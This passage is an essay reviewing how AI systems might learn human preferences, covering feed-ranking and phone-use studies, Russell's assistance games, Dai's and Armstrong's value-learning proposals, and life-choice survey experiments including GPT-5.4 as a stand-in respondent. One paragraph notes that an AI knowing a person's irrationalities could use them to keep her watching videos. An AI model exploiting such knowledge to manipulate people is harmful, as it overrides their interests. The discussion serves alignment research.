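Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about twenty per user, by what each user had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users judged only single tweets, so we can't tell from the study whether they would endorse such a feed after thinking about it or be embarrassed by it.

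Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) come closer to life-level preferences in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, because they asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated moderately with those in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30), and weakly and negatively with those in posts the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

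Some kinds of engagement matched people's stated values better than others. Among Democrats, the correlation with stated values was 0.41 for reposts, 0.25 for likes and −0.07 for replies. Among Republicans, it was 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. People often reply to a post because it annoys them, yet X's algorithm has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If so, it has given the most weight to the least reliable sign of what people value. The engagement figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people, and the study didn't test whether replies cause the mismatch. But the results suggest that weighting kinds of behaviour differently could fix much of what excluding behaviour is meant to fix.

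In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much phone use people would avoid if they could stick to their own plans. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits that took effect the next day and, in most cases, couldn't be overridden on the spot. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use, and use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the time-limit feature for three weeks.

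A separate random group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps for 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted, and 12 minutes less a day in the second three-week period after the payments ended. This is evidence of habit, meaning that using an app less now makes people want it less later. Habit also magnifies lapses, since an extra half hour tonight makes another more likely tomorrow. Using an economic model that accounts for habit, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day.

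If the woman were average, about 37 of her 120 minutes a night would be a lapse. That is a reason to distrust her viewing history, but most of it would still reflect what she would choose in advance. But in *Digital addiction: Evidence and policy implications*, a later policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 for 13 per cent. Making the same correction for everyone would be badly wrong for both groups. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, which probably increased the effect. The experiment also took place in 2020, before short videos were as widespread as they are now.

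Its benchmark was what people would choose for themselves in advance, usually for the next day or the next few weeks. Such a choice is more considered than reaching for the phone, but much narrower than a view about how to spend a decade. Someone could keep to a limit of 83 minutes and still reject the idea of ten years of use at that level. Overuse also doesn't mean that the apps make people worse off overall. Allcott and colleagues estimated the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is small compared with most estimates of what the platforms are worth to their users.

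The best evidence in the study is behavioural. People told the researchers that they wanted to use their phones less, and their answers were believable because they set limits on their use and kept them for weeks.

Asking people what they like also has problems. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims as true or false. Participants could consult advice, which the researchers had written by hand in eight styles that an AI assistant might use. They learned after each claim whether they had judged it correctly, and they ranked the styles at the end.

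The advice style people clearly liked best surrounded the key fact with tangential context, and it did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Stating the key evidence directly and reasoning through it step by step both clearly improved accuracy, but people ranked them in the middle. Even advice containing deliberate absurdities, such as a baseball player who took up underwater ping-pong, significantly improved accuracy. Every style made people more confident, whether or not it made them more accurate.

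Each style appeared with only five claims, so some of the differences may be due to the claims rather than the styles. The rankings were also stated preferences, so the study doesn't support replacing behaviour with whatever people say they like. People may have legitimately valued speed and ease over accuracy, or they may not have noticed which advice was helping. One way to find out would be to show them their own scores and ask again. Their considered answer would then depend on a record of their behaviour.

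### What behaviour can tell a learner that answers can't

Edelman (2021) criticises revealed preferences in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* but explains well why they are so hard to replace. They are detailed, reflect people's actual circumstances, and leave records that others can check. They also show which priorities people still act on given everything else they have to do.

One version of this argument is that the woman's payment for a year of lessons is harder to dismiss than her choice of the cello decade, because she gave up money that she could have spent on something else. She gave up nothing when she chose the decade, and she may have chosen it partly because it sounded better. Participants in a study often give the answers they think the researchers want.

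But how much someone gives up for a choice can't be all that matters. At two hours a night for six nights a week, she spends more than 600 hours a year on videos, which is far more than most people give up for music lessons. The lessons seem to be better evidence because she agreed in advance to what they would require, when she could compare them with the alternatives. She gives her time to the videos a few seconds at a time and never considers the total.

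Behaviour also reveals details that nobody would think to mention. A description of a decade won't specify that she prefers slow pieces when she is tired, skips any lesson with a loud introduction and practises more when the cello is already out of its case. A system designed to help her play would need this information, but asking her for all of it would be too burdensome. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that surveys typically yield orders of magnitude less data than platforms collect by observing users, which is one reason many platforms already combine the two.

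Edelman points out that people who aren't introspective or articulate can still make choices. A learner that accepts only considered judgements about a whole life will learn most about people who enjoy discussing their lives, and its conclusions about everyone else will be guesses. Someone who has cooked for her neighbours every Sunday for twenty years may have nothing interesting to say about her life plan, but her cooking for them is surely evidence of what she would endorse.

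Edelman also describes cases where even careful choices mislead. A mother takes a job at a company called Soulcrushingjobs.com because it is the only way to feed her children. No model of self-control would flag her decision as a mistake, because she isn't being impulsive, but it would be perverse to infer that she wants that kind of working life. Her choice shows only which of her available options was best, while asking which life she would prefer can bring in options she was never offered. Edelman's remedy is to ask what she was looking for when she chose, and to use her answers to count only the choices that express her values.

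The case for excluding behaviour is strongest for the thirtieth minute of scrolling and for angry replies, where people react quickly to content that an algorithm has selected to provoke them. It is weak for follows, time limits and lessons paid for in advance. A designer who can't distinguish the two kinds of behaviour might do better to exclude both, at least if mistaking a compulsion for a goal is much worse than missing a goal. But distinguishing them may be possible, since reposts and replies differed sharply in the study by Epstein and colleagues.

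Suppose that three months later the woman has gone to two of her twelve cello lessons. A system that learns only from her choice between decades will keep booking them. Her absences are a good reason to ask whether she has changed her mind, though they don't prove it, since the lessons might clash with her job or the teacher might be awful. She might well want the system to take her attendance record into account. But even if she endorses this, the strict version can't use the record, although it is supposed to give her endorsements the final say.

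## Proposals for building AI on judgements about a life

The best-known proposal for defining preferences by whole lives would let a system use the woman's attendance record. This proposal, from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), defines preferences with a thought experiment. Someone watches two films, each showing a future life she might lead, in enough detail to give her a virtual experience of living it. She then says which life she prefers, or that she doesn't mind either way.

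As in Parfit's global theories, the person judges each life as a whole, and her verdict needn't be the sum of her verdicts on its moments. Russell compares two sequences of momentary happiness: 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40, but someone could prefer the second without breaking any mathematical law. Preferences in Russell's sense cover everything she might care about, including other people, whereas Parfit's theories are about what is good for her.

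### Russell's films and the evidence for them

Russell bases his design on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. So the machine is trying to predict which of the films a person would prefer, using behaviour as evidence.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses "behaviour" broadly to include commands, requests, permissions and inaction, as well as the artefacts and social structures that people have made. The woman's choice between two decades therefore counts as behaviour, along with her viewing history and her missed lessons.

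One of his reasons for the third principle is that it is probably meaningless to say a preference exists if it affects no choice, actual or hypothetical. This reason doesn't require a machine to study everyday behaviour, because choosing between the films is itself a hypothetical choice. His other reason is practical. A machine that knew nothing about people's preferences would be no use to them, and examples of behaviour are everywhere. Even an alien who visited Earth while everyone was away on holiday could learn something about their preferences from the vases, which stand in the middle of tables because people don't want them to fall and break.

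The machine learns in what Russell calls an assistance game, his newer name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. As *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes it, the machine starts with a probability for each reward the person might be pursuing and updates these probabilities as they interact.

Suppose the machine starts at even odds that the woman would choose the cello film. With the figures used earlier, one night of cello in a week was about three times as likely if she would choose that film, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Then she picks the cello decade from two short descriptions. Suppose that 90 per cent of people who would choose the cello film pick that description, and so do 45 per cent of people who wouldn't, because it sounds better. If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise unrelated, her answer doubles the odds to 6 to 1,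 or about 86 per cent. On these made-up figures, a week with one night of cello and mostly videos otherwise is stronger evidence that she would choose the cello film than her picking its description.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that when two preferences would leave identical records, a later statement from the person may be essential to settle which one she has.

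The percentages in such a calculation have to come from a model of how people fall short of their own preferences, and nobody has a good one. Russell thinks people fall far short, and he estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion choices of movement in a lifetime. To show how hard it would be to find the best sequence, he imagines a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest of 2019 listing every possible sequence of English words. After a year, it would have reached sequences eleven words long. People cope by pursuing near-term goals inside larger ones, and they rarely reconsider the larger ones. The woman on the sofa, for example, chooses between this clip and the next and doesn't think about spending the decade differently.

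Russell's example of a mistake is a losing move by the Go champion Lee Sedol against the program AlphaGo. An observer can tell that the move was a mistake, and not a sign that Lee wanted to lose, because everyone knows that a Go player is trying to win. The woman's case is harder because nobody has told the machine what she is trying to do with her evenings.

If the method works, it produces a separate model for each person that predicts which life she would prefer. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that nobody he knows in the field thinks there is one set of values for everybody, in reply to the charge that alignment means choosing one. Each model's predictions are also uncertain. If the model is uncertain whether the woman would choose the cello film, the machine has a reason to ask before hiding her phone and to let her switch the machine off.

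### What the films leave out

Russell says nobody could carry out the experiment in practice. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a response to his book by a newcomer to the field, objects that there are far too many possible lives for a person to take in, and probably too many for any computer to compare in full physical detail. Someone therefore has to simplify them, and it isn't clear where to start.

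Suppose a designer reduces a decade to twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the woman plays an instrument and whether she lives near her sister. That already allows 2^20, or 1,048,576, different decades. Finding her favourite by showing her two at a time and keeping the winner would take 1,048,575 comparisons. At two minutes per comparison, eight hours every day, this would take her about twelve years, which is longer than the decade itself.

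A learner can avoid this by assuming that each fact raises or lowers the value of a life by a fixed amount, which leaves only twenty numbers to estimate. But then living near her sister has the same value whether or not the two are on speaking terms. The assumption ignores how the parts of a life affect each other, which is what asking about a whole life was meant to capture.

Whoever writes the descriptions also influences the answers. The woman chose the cello decade, but in that description she spent her evenings seeing friends as well as playing, and the other description didn't mention any friends. She may have chosen it for the friends. If so, and a designer labels her answer "cello", the system will book lessons when she wanted company. Written life stories like those that Abdel Haq and colleagues showed to Americans have the same problem, since any story leaves out most of a life.

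Russell anticipates part of this objection. A school-leaver whose careers adviser offers her a choice between "librarian" and "coal miner" may reasonably be unsure, because she doesn't know how much she would mind coal dust, she can't work out how she would make the best of either career, and the local mine might close. Her pick is only indirect evidence of what she prefers. But Russell thinks there is still a fact about which life she would choose, just as there is a fact about whether he would like durian, a smelly fruit he has deliberately avoided trying. He also expects that people could often tell which life they preferred from a fairly incomplete description of the two.

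He is probably right about a choice between a happy marriage and a long prison sentence. He is less clearly right about the cello and the videos, where one more detail, such as the friends, could easily reverse the answer. A designer can't tell in advance which choices are this sensitive to detail without knowing a good deal about what the person cares about.

Russell also makes a more modest claim. He argues that for a machine to avoid disaster, adults need only be able to recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in detail. This is much easier to believe if the film includes the catastrophe, but a film of one person's life might not. If a famine kills millions in a country she never hears about, her film is the same as it would have been without the famine. Russell's later definition avoids this problem by referring to "lotteries over complete futures", meaning gambles over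 everything that might happen, but a complete future is even harder to show someone than a life.

The film test also assumes that people's choices would be roughly consistent. Someone's choices are inconsistent if they accept every step from fifty superb years to an endless dull life but still prefer the first life to the last. Russell replies that a machine can satisfy only the consistent part of anyone's preferences. He imagines a customer who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage, but would rather have any of them than go without. A robot can sensibly bring any of the three. But the same approach could leave a great deal undecided when the choice is between whole lives.

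### Dai's two stages

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, has sketched a proposal closer to the strict version. It concerns ambitious value learning, the attempt to infer a utility function good enough for a very powerful AI to maximise. One worry is that people's values depend on what happens to them. If a year abroad would leave the woman with different values than a year at home, it's hard to say which utility function the AI should infer.

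Dai suggests learning it in two stages:

1. Learn from the person as she is now how she wants her life to go while she works out her values. She might want a safe place to think, other people to talk to, and an AI that helps with philosophical problems but doesn't otherwise push her in any direction.
2. Predict the lives that fit these wishes, and learn her full utility function only from those lives.

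The first stage would only have to establish the conditions under which the woman would trust herself to decide between the cello and videos, such as a few months of good sleep and a phone without a video feed. The AI would then predict what she would come to value under those conditions, so tonight's scrolling wouldn't directly affect the result. This division seems sensible because someone can be very unsure what matters in life and still know a fair amount about what helps her think.

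Dai's proposal still relies partly on behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described it as using two small parts of everything a person would do: her answers now about how she wants her life to go, and her behaviour in the future lives she prefers. The AI predicts that future behaviour instead of observing it.

Shah's main reply was that Dai still needed a mistake model and had in effect chosen one. On this model, anything people do could be a mistake, but they are never mistaken when they say how they want their life to go. Shah thought this was better than most mistake models and might work. But it would still be an assumption the designer built in, and it could be false. For example, people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, but they might have been better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

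Dai answered that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. He wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely and with good results. If he did know, he might let it do so and save himself the trouble of working out his values alone. Shah agreed that the assumption was false and that the AI would therefore miss the true utility function, but said it might still find one close enough to give people a great future.

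How much this matters depends on what kind of mistake people make. If the woman misjudges how much she would enjoy practising, a system that acts on her choice of decade will give her years of evenings that suit her badly. If she underestimates how long she needs to think, she can presumably notice and ask for more time. But some mistakes at the first stage would prevent their own correction. A woman from a strict sect might say she wants to work out her values among fellow believers, without outside books. The lives that fit those wishes will mostly confirm what she already believes.

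The second stage also has problems. Suppose the AI predicts a hundred lives that fit the woman's wishes, and she devotes herself to music in 60 of them and to medicine in 40. Dai doesn't say how to combine the two sets of values, and averaging them might lead the AI to recommend a half-hearted attempt at both, which she would reject in all hundred lives. She will presumably have bad nights in those lives too, so the AI needs another mistake model to interpret them. The AI must also predict years of her thinking accurately, which is well beyond what anyone can check.

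### Armstrong's short questions

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour can't reveal preferences without further assumptions, starts from much smaller judgements. He observes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but a question can bring others to mind immediately. He wants to know how a person would react to a brief prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television in the background. She only has to picture two situations and judge one to be better, without answering the prompt. For instance, she might judge that it's worse for a friend to believe a lie about who is sleeping with whom than to know the truth.

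Armstrong represents such a judgement as a function J of two sets of imagined states, A and B. The sign of J shows which one the person prefers, its size shows how strongly, and swapping the two reverses the sign:

J(A, B) = −J(B, A)

Nobody could put every possible prompt to a person, so the AI has to estimate most of her reactions. Armstrong considers only short prompts given within a short period, such as a week, and each must be the first she would receive in that period. These limits are meant to stop the AI from changing her values instead of measuring them. He allows questions about unfamiliar problems, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. He calls these one-step hypotheticals because they concern what she would think on first meeting the problem, not what a cleverer version of her would think.

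Armstrong believes that these judgements avoid his impossibility result, which was about behaviour, because they occur in a person's mental model of the world. He acknowledges that identifying preferences with such judgements is itself a normative assumption. This approach also requires him to find out which brain states represent the cello, or being rich, and he proposes to do this by testing which internal states best predict facts about the world.

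His broader plan is to combine the judgements into one utility function for that person at that time. In simplified form,

U = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ · uᵢ

Here uᵢ scores outcomes by a single preference, wᵢ is the strength of that preference, and mᵢ is an adjustment based on the person's preferences about her preferences. Suppose the woman's desire for videos has strength 5 and her desire to play the cello has strength 2. If she strongly wishes she wanted videos less, the adjustment for videos might be 0.3, and the cello outweighs videos by 2 to 1.5. If she only vaguely wishes this, the adjustment might be 0.9, and videos outweigh the cello by 4.5 to 2.

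A global theory would give no separate weight to the desire for videos in either case. Armstrong counts momentary desires and lets reflective desires raise or lower their weight. His approach therefore fits Heathwood's view that a weak aversion shouldn't necessarily override a pleasure that someone regularly enjoys.

Armstrong wants the initial judgements to be as close as possible to an "unvarnished initial reaction", so they aren't endorsements. Something like endorsement enters only through the adjustments, which the AI also has to learn from short prompts.

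In this respect Armstrong's method is nearly the opposite of Russell's thought experiment, where two films of entire lives would be extremely long prompts. After a virtual experience of both decades, the woman would have twenty years of extra memories and might no longer have the values the machine was meant to learn. Armstrong's prompts would leave her much as she was, but she couldn't learn much from them about ten years of evenings. Anyone who asks people about whole lives faces this trade-off, because a fuller description makes the choice better informed but is also more likely to change the person choosing.

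Answers to short prompts also depend on wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for one. They choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent mortality rate. They may also choose A over B and then give B the higher score. Armstrong expects such contradictions and thinks their pattern is informative. If the woman favours the cello when a question mentions her youth, and videos when it mentions a hard day at work, he would count both reactions and look for a compromise.

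Armstrong is more worried about questions on which people have no settled view. He told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is hard to deal with. People usually haven't considered the whole of the situation in front of them and have to fit it into categories that don't quite match. This is presumably a serious problem for choices between lives, since hardly anybody has compared two complete decades.

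The person may also reject the result. Armstrong points out that if an AI tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably reject its answer, partly because they don't like having values imposed on them. He suggests that involving them in the process might help. If the woman still rejects the finished utility function, she doesn't endorse it, even if it combines her judgements faithfully.

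*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, warns that an AI that learns both a person's preferences and her irrationalities can predict what she will do, which gives it power over her. A system that knows the woman can't resist a video at eleven at night could use this to help her get to bed or to keep her watching. The warning also applies to Russell's and Dai's proposals.

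### Coherent extrapolated volition and the strict version

All three proposals resemble coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. Roughly, the AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes would then agree. Russell's films give people more knowledge but don't otherwise improve them, and he wants a separate model of each person. Dai's proposal is the closest to Yudkowsky's, since its second stage relies on what someone would value after long reflection, but Dai lets that person choose the conditions for the reflection. Armstrong calls his one-step hypotheticals the "very first tentative step" of coherent extrapolated volition, and he stops there because he doesn't want to turn the person into somebody else. Extrapolating further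 may correct more of a person's mistakes, but it makes the result harder for her to check.

Russell, Dai and Armstrong would all use some behaviour as data. Russell makes it the ultimate source of information about preferences, Dai would learn from behaviour in the lives people prefer, and Armstrong would use behaviour as a clue to people's inner judgements. No prominent writer seems to defend the strict version, which would exclude behaviour entirely.

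*Constructive Alignment* comes fairly close with a criterion called reflective endorsement, which scores a whole trajectory τ, meaning the course that events actually took:

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

Here θ_T stands for the person's preferences at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied she would be with the trajectory given those preferences. D is high if she would judge that some readily available change would have been better. If the woman looks back on ten years of videos and thinks she could easily have spent that time better, the trajectory gets a bad score, even if she wanted every clip when it started. But the formula doesn't restrict what data a system may use to estimate her final preferences, so the system could use her viewing history.

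One argument for the strict version rests more on incentives than on evidence. Netflix once based its recommendations on customers' DVD ratings, which are stated preferences. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, the company found revealed preferences more useful for its business, and switched to measuring engagement and eventually whether customers kept subscribing. A company that starts out using behaviour only as a clue to what people would endorse may be tempted to make the same switch. An outsider could check a complete ban on behavioural data more easily than a promise to interpret the data in the customer's favour.

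## Asking people to choose between whole lives

Economists have run a much shorter version of Russell's experiment, replacing each of his two hypothetical films with a few paragraphs of text. They wanted to know how much money people would give up to live longer.

Economists usually estimate the value of a life from the extra pay for risky jobs. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar one and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year. If 10,000 people take it, they earn an extra $10 million in total and about one more of them dies, so an economist would value a life at $10 million. Luttmer (2024), in *Living Large or Long*, points out that this method depends on workers correctly judging very small probabilities. Abdel Haq and colleagues add that the jobs may differ in other ways, and that people who accept dangerous work may not be typical. A choice between two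 completed lives avoids these problems because each story gives the person's lifespan and earnings.

### The life-story experiment

A research assistant wrote 28 stories by early November 2022, before language models were widely available, and Abdel Haq and colleagues later edited them. Half are about women and half about men. Each is a few paragraphs long and covers the person's work, family, friends, hobbies and death.

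The researchers published a sample pair of life stories that they did not use in the experiment. One story is about Mia, who grows up in a poor musical family in Tennessee and tours with her brothers playing folk music. She collects cowboy boots, never marries, earns $83,000 a year and dies of meningitis at 73. The person in the other story has a happy marriage, meaningful work and a household income of $124,000, but goes through a failed adoption and dies of cancer at 79.

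For each pair, a computer randomised five things:

- each person's age at death, between 60 and 90
- each household's annual income, between two-thirds and four-thirds of a typical figure for that story
- the year of death, between 2000 and 2019
- whether one of the stories mentioned hardship at work, which happened in a quarter of pairs
- whether one of the stories mentioned good health before the final illness, which also happened in a quarter of pairs

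Randomising these details partly solves a problem with the woman's choice between decades, in which the cello came with friends. Income varied independently of everything else in a story, so the researchers could estimate its effect on people's choices. They couldn't do this for marriage, friendship or a beloved hobby, which stayed the same in every version of a story. To find out whether the woman wanted the cello or the friends, a designer would need at least four descriptions of her decade, covering every combination of the two.

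The researchers recruited Americans in March and April 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read six pairs and said which life they would prefer for themselves. Of the 3,746 people who finished, 3,050 remained after the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or seemed to be using AI. About four weeks later, 2,162 of them completed a second survey with six more pairs, one of which they had already seen. After weighting the sample to resemble the adult population, the researchers had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people.

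The typical respondent spent 2.2 minutes on each pair, about thirty times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent comparing two clips of a robot. That still isn't long for judging two lives. Nobody questioned the respondents' choices or showed them their earlier answers, so the experiment measured stated preferences rather than endorsements. The respondents were also choosing between strangers' lives, which most of them could never have led.

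People's choices clearly responded to income, length of life and hardship at work. Their responses to good health and year of birth were too noisy to interpret. The full human results are in a companion paper, also called *Living Large or Long*, which was still unpublished in May 2026. But Tomáš Jagelka, who worked on both papers, gave some figures in an interview with the Slovak Academy of Sciences. A typical American earning $80,000 a year would give up about $7,000 a year, or $270,000 in total, to live in good health to 81 instead of 80. That total is more than three years' income. People aged 70 would give up about twice as much as people under 40.

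### How much one answer reveals

When people saw the same pair again after four weeks, they chose the same life 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The test-retest correlation was 0.49, which is the share of repeated choices that agreed minus the share that didn't. Two different people who saw the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.22.

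Abdel Haq and colleagues explain these figures with a simple mistake model. Each person has a fixed preference between the two lives. With probability ν she ignores it and answers at random, and otherwise she reports it correctly. Her two answers are sure to agree only if neither was random, and when at least one was random they agree half the time. The test-retest correlation therefore equals the probability that neither answer was random:

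(1 − ν)² = 0.489, so ν = 1 − √0.489 ≈ 0.301

On this model, people answer at random about 30 per cent of the time. Half of the random answers happen to be right, so the chance that one answer matches the person's true preference is

0.699 + 0.301 / 2 ≈ 0.85

Asking again seems to be an easy way to improve on this. If someone answers five times and her errors are independent, the chance that at least three answers are right is

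0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² ≈ 0.44 + 0.39 + 0.14 ≈ 0.97

In practice, repeated answers are unlikely to be independent. If someone asks the woman five times in one evening, she will remember her first answer and probably stick to it. If the questions come four weeks apart, as they did in the experiment, five answers take sixteen weeks, and she may change her mind in the meantime.

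A more serious problem is that the same description can mislead her in the same way all five times, for example by leaving out how dull scales are. The format of the question also affects the answer. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave weight to different features of the same options depending on whether they chose between them or put a number on each. Repeating a question in one format will repeat whatever bias that format introduces.

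Suppose that on one pair in ten, a misleading description makes her lean towards the life she wouldn't want if she knew more. The test-retest correlation would still be 0.49, because she leans the same way each time, and the researchers would count the mistake as her preference. A single answer would be right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of five answers 88 per cent. Asking more times could not raise this above 90 per cent.

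The calculation also assumes that people answer at random equally often on every pair. They might instead be certain about half of the pairs and have no idea about the rest. The test-retest correlation would then be 0.50, almost exactly what the researchers found. But a single answer would be right only 75 per cent of the time, and so would the majority of five, because repeating a question doesn't help when the person is guessing. The experiment repeated only one pair per person, and only once, so it can't easily distinguish this possibility from the one the researchers assumed.

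A designer who can ask only five questions would probably learn more by changing the description each time, for instance by adding the scales, removing the friends or reversing the order, because the woman is then less likely to repeat the same error. If her answers conflict, the designer can also show her the conflict and ask what she makes of it, which comes closer to finding out what she endorses than taking her most common answer does.

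### Why this works better for populations

People agreed with their own earlier answers more often than they agreed with each other, so they must have different preferences as well as making random errors. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average pair, about 80 per cent of people truly prefer one life and 20 per cent the other. Random answers make the split look closer than it is:

0.80 × 0.70 + 0.15 ≈ 0.71

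A researcher who sees a split of 71 to 29 can run this calculation backwards to recover the 80 per cent, without knowing which answers were random. If a thousand people judge the same pair, the observed split will usually be within three percentage points of what the whole population would give. The correction doesn't work for a single person. If the woman picks the cello decade once, there is a 15 per cent chance on this model that she prefers the other one, and the researcher cannot tell from her answer whether she does.

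Health researchers have found the same pattern. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* describes a survey that respondents took twice, which estimated how much each of 36 health problems would reduce their quality of life. For individuals, the two sets of estimates agreed poorly on 23 of the problems and moderately on 12. But the averages across all respondents typically changed by only 0.004, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

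Estimating trade-offs for one person is even harder. The $7,000 figure comes from pooling the choices of thousands of people who saw different incomes and ages at death. Each person made at most twelve choices, far too few to estimate how much they value each of the 28 stories and five randomised details.

### Language models as stand-ins for respondents

Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and told it that it was an adult American. In one version it had to answer immediately, and in another it could reason first. The human results hadn't been published, so GPT-5.4 couldn't have learned them in training.

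GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person's choice 66 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 per cent when it reasoned first, compared with 61 per cent for another human respondent. Its answers were much less random than a person's, and it tended to choose the life that most people prefer, which is a good way to predict a stranger. Its higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that it understands people better than they understand each other.

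The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 per cent when it reasoned first, assuming that it picked at random in the remaining pairs. The estimates have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so GPT-5.4 may have correctly inferred the majority's preference in every pair.

Their model also implies how well different sources would predict what one particular person truly prefers, as opposed to what she happens to answer.

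| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's true preference |
|---|---|
| Another person's answer | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 73% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 75% |
| Perfect knowledge of what the majority prefers | 80% |
| One answer from the person herself | 85% |

A two-minute answer from the woman is therefore a better guide to her preference than perfect knowledge of what most people want. A more capable language model wouldn't change this unless it had information about her specifically.

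The researchers tried telling GPT-5.4 about the person whose choice it was predicting. They first gave it her age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added her answers to eight questions about her attitudes, such as how important living a long life was to her. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the correlation between its predictions and people's choices rose from 0.326 to 0.330 with the demographic details, and to 0.356 with the attitudes as well. When it reasoned first, the correlation rose from 0.356 to 0.360 with the demographic details, but fell to 0.331 when the attitudes were added. The extra information changed many of its predictions but on the whole didn't bring them closer to the person's own choices. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish whether a language model can reveal an individual's preferences.

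The result gives reason to doubt that a short questionnaire is enough to infer the woman's preferences between whole lives. Eight ratings are very little data, though, and years of diaries or conversations might work better.

Even for populations, a model can get better at predicting choices while getting worse at measuring trade-offs. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued extra years of life 44 per cent more highly than people did. Reasoning first made it better at predicting choices but raised that figure to 126 per cent. The order of the stories also affected its immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement human surveys, for example by testing the questions cheaply beforehand.

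A system could also start with a language model's prediction and update it with the person's own answer. Suppose GPT-5.4 immediately picks the first of two lives and the woman picks the second. On the researchers' model, GPT-5.4's choice gives odds of 73 to 27 in favour of the first life, and her answer gives odds of 85 to 15 in favour of the second. Combining them leaves about a two-thirds chance that she truly prefers the second life. This is sensible if she is a typical respondent, but if she has unusual tastes, the prediction will keep lowering the system's confidence in her correct answers, and she will have to repeat herself more often than other people to get the life she wants.

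### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

A choice between two lives shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Health economists have long measured how strong one person's preference is by adjusting one of the options until she can't choose between them.

One of these is the standard gamble, which researchers developed from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The person imagines living with an illness for the rest of her life. She can accept this, or she can take a treatment that restores her to full health with probability p and otherwise kills her immediately. The interviewer varies p until she is indifferent. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, she is indifferent when p is 0.8. If full health has a value of 1 and death has a value of 0, then

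value of the illness = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Many people find probabilities difficult and dislike taking risks, so George Torrance and colleagues devised a simpler method called the time trade-off. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* shows how it works in practice. In 2022, interviewers described life with a genetic disease that makes the skin blister easily, and asked members of the British public whether they would prefer ten years of that life or a shorter life in full health. They then varied the length of the healthy life until the person was indifferent. If someone thinks that seven healthy years are as good as ten years with frequent headaches, the calculation is

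10 × value of a year with headaches = 7 × 1, so the value is 0.7

An interviewer could likewise ask the woman whether she would accept nine years with cello evenings in place of ten with videos. She would presumably refuse, and she might refuse to give up even a month. Her refusal would suggest that her preference for the cello is weak compared with her wish to stay alive, but it wouldn't help a designer much in deciding whether to interrupt tonight's videos.

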